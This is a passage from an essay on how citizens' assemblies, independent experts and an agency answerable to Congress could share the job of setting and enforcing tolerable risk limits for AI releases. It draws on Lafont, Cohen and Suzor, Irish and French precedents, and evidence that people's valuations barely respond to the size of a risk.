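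Suppose an assembly of 100 people, chosen by lottery, votes 70 to 30 for a risk limit of 1 in a million. A citizen who thinks the limit much too strict may hear that people just like her supported it, but others just like her opposed it, and she can't tell which group she would have joined. The lottery gives her a reason to think the assembly was fair, but not that its decision was right by her own values.

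One reply to Lafont's objection is that we often defer to others, such as juries, and that this deference is not blind if we can read the evidence and the reasons and know that the members had nothing to gain. The objection also applies at least as strongly to a developer's safety staff. The public did not choose them either, they are much less representative of the public, and they may own shares in the company.

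Neither reply shows that an assembly should have the last word. But Lafont thinks mini-publics can still inform public debate and challenge official policy, as long as they do not replace everyone else's judgement. The Irish case meets her objection almost completely, because every voter could accept or reject the assembly's recommendation. If she is right, a process that scores higher on the Democracy Levels is not always more democratic. An assembly at level 2, whose proposal an elected legislature can reject for stated reasons, may have a better claim to speak for the public than one at level 3 that nobody can overrule.

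### Argument instead of agreement

Cohen and Suzor doubt that orderly discussion is enough. A group that aims for consensus can hide its internal disagreements, and people who speak in the approved way tend to do better. It is also hard to assemble everyone a general-purpose model affects, because new uses keep creating new victims and beneficiaries. Cohen and Suzor therefore want people to be able to contest a company's decisions from outside. This requires that people can organise, that power is divided among separate bodies, and that there are sources of information the company does not control.

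The record so far gives them some support. Angry local opposition has made data centres an election issue in both American parties, while no formal forum is known to have changed a release decision. People can also contest a technology without being invited to. Cohen and Suzor mention activists in San Francisco who put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars.

However, open conflict favours people with money and time, and investors in AI have plenty of money. It also resembles the mobilising that Dzur blames for penal populism. Protesters may be able to stop a project, but they rarely have to say how much risk they would accept. Cohen and Suzor want contestation alongside deliberation, which seems right. An assembly can propose a limit, and everyone else should then be free to challenge it.

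### Who could do what

The evidence could support a division of labour in which the public sets the aims and the tolerable risk, experts do the measuring, and a body that answers to elected politicians decides. A forum post from August 2026, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, proposes a similar division. Assemblies would say what a society values and how much risk it will bear, set limits on emergency action in advance, and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because that work is urgent and may involve dangerous information.

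In the United States, Congress might begin by creating an agency that could block a release. It would also convene an assembly of several hundred people, who would hear from developers, their critics, and people who stood to gain or lose from AI. The members would decide which harms should count and recommend the highest tolerable chance of each. Their recommendation would take effect unless Congress voted to change it and published its reasons. This arrangement corresponds to level 2.

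Specialists not paid by the developers would then work out which capabilities would take a model over the limit, test each new model and publish how uncertain their results were. The agency would apply the limit and answer to Congress, and companies and campaigners could challenge its decisions in court. A new assembly would review the limit every few years. Citizens would not have to meet for each release, so the slowness of assemblies would matter little, and they would not need to know any secret methods. The arrangement would also meet Austin's minimum standard for governing AI, which is that it be representative, transparent and accountable.

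Most parts of the AI plan have precedents, but nobody has yet combined them for AI. Ireland connected an assembly to a binding decision, and British nuclear regulators published tolerable levels of risk and defended them at a public inquiry. The forum post cites the French climate convention to show that assemblies can apply shared values. But the French government set the convention's target, a cut in emissions of at least 40 per cent by 2030, and asked the citizens for ways to reach it. The AI plan would nearly reverse these roles, so the convention is a less close precedent than it appears.

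Setting the tolerable risk is the weakest point of the plan, because people's feelings about a danger barely respond to its size. In an American experiment from the early 1990s, researchers asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. An assembly might be just as insensitive to the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and no trial on AI has tested whether discussion helps. Comparisons with familiar risks, like those that British nuclear regulators offered, might help, but the choice of comparisons could easily change the result by a factor of ten, and experts would probably choose them.
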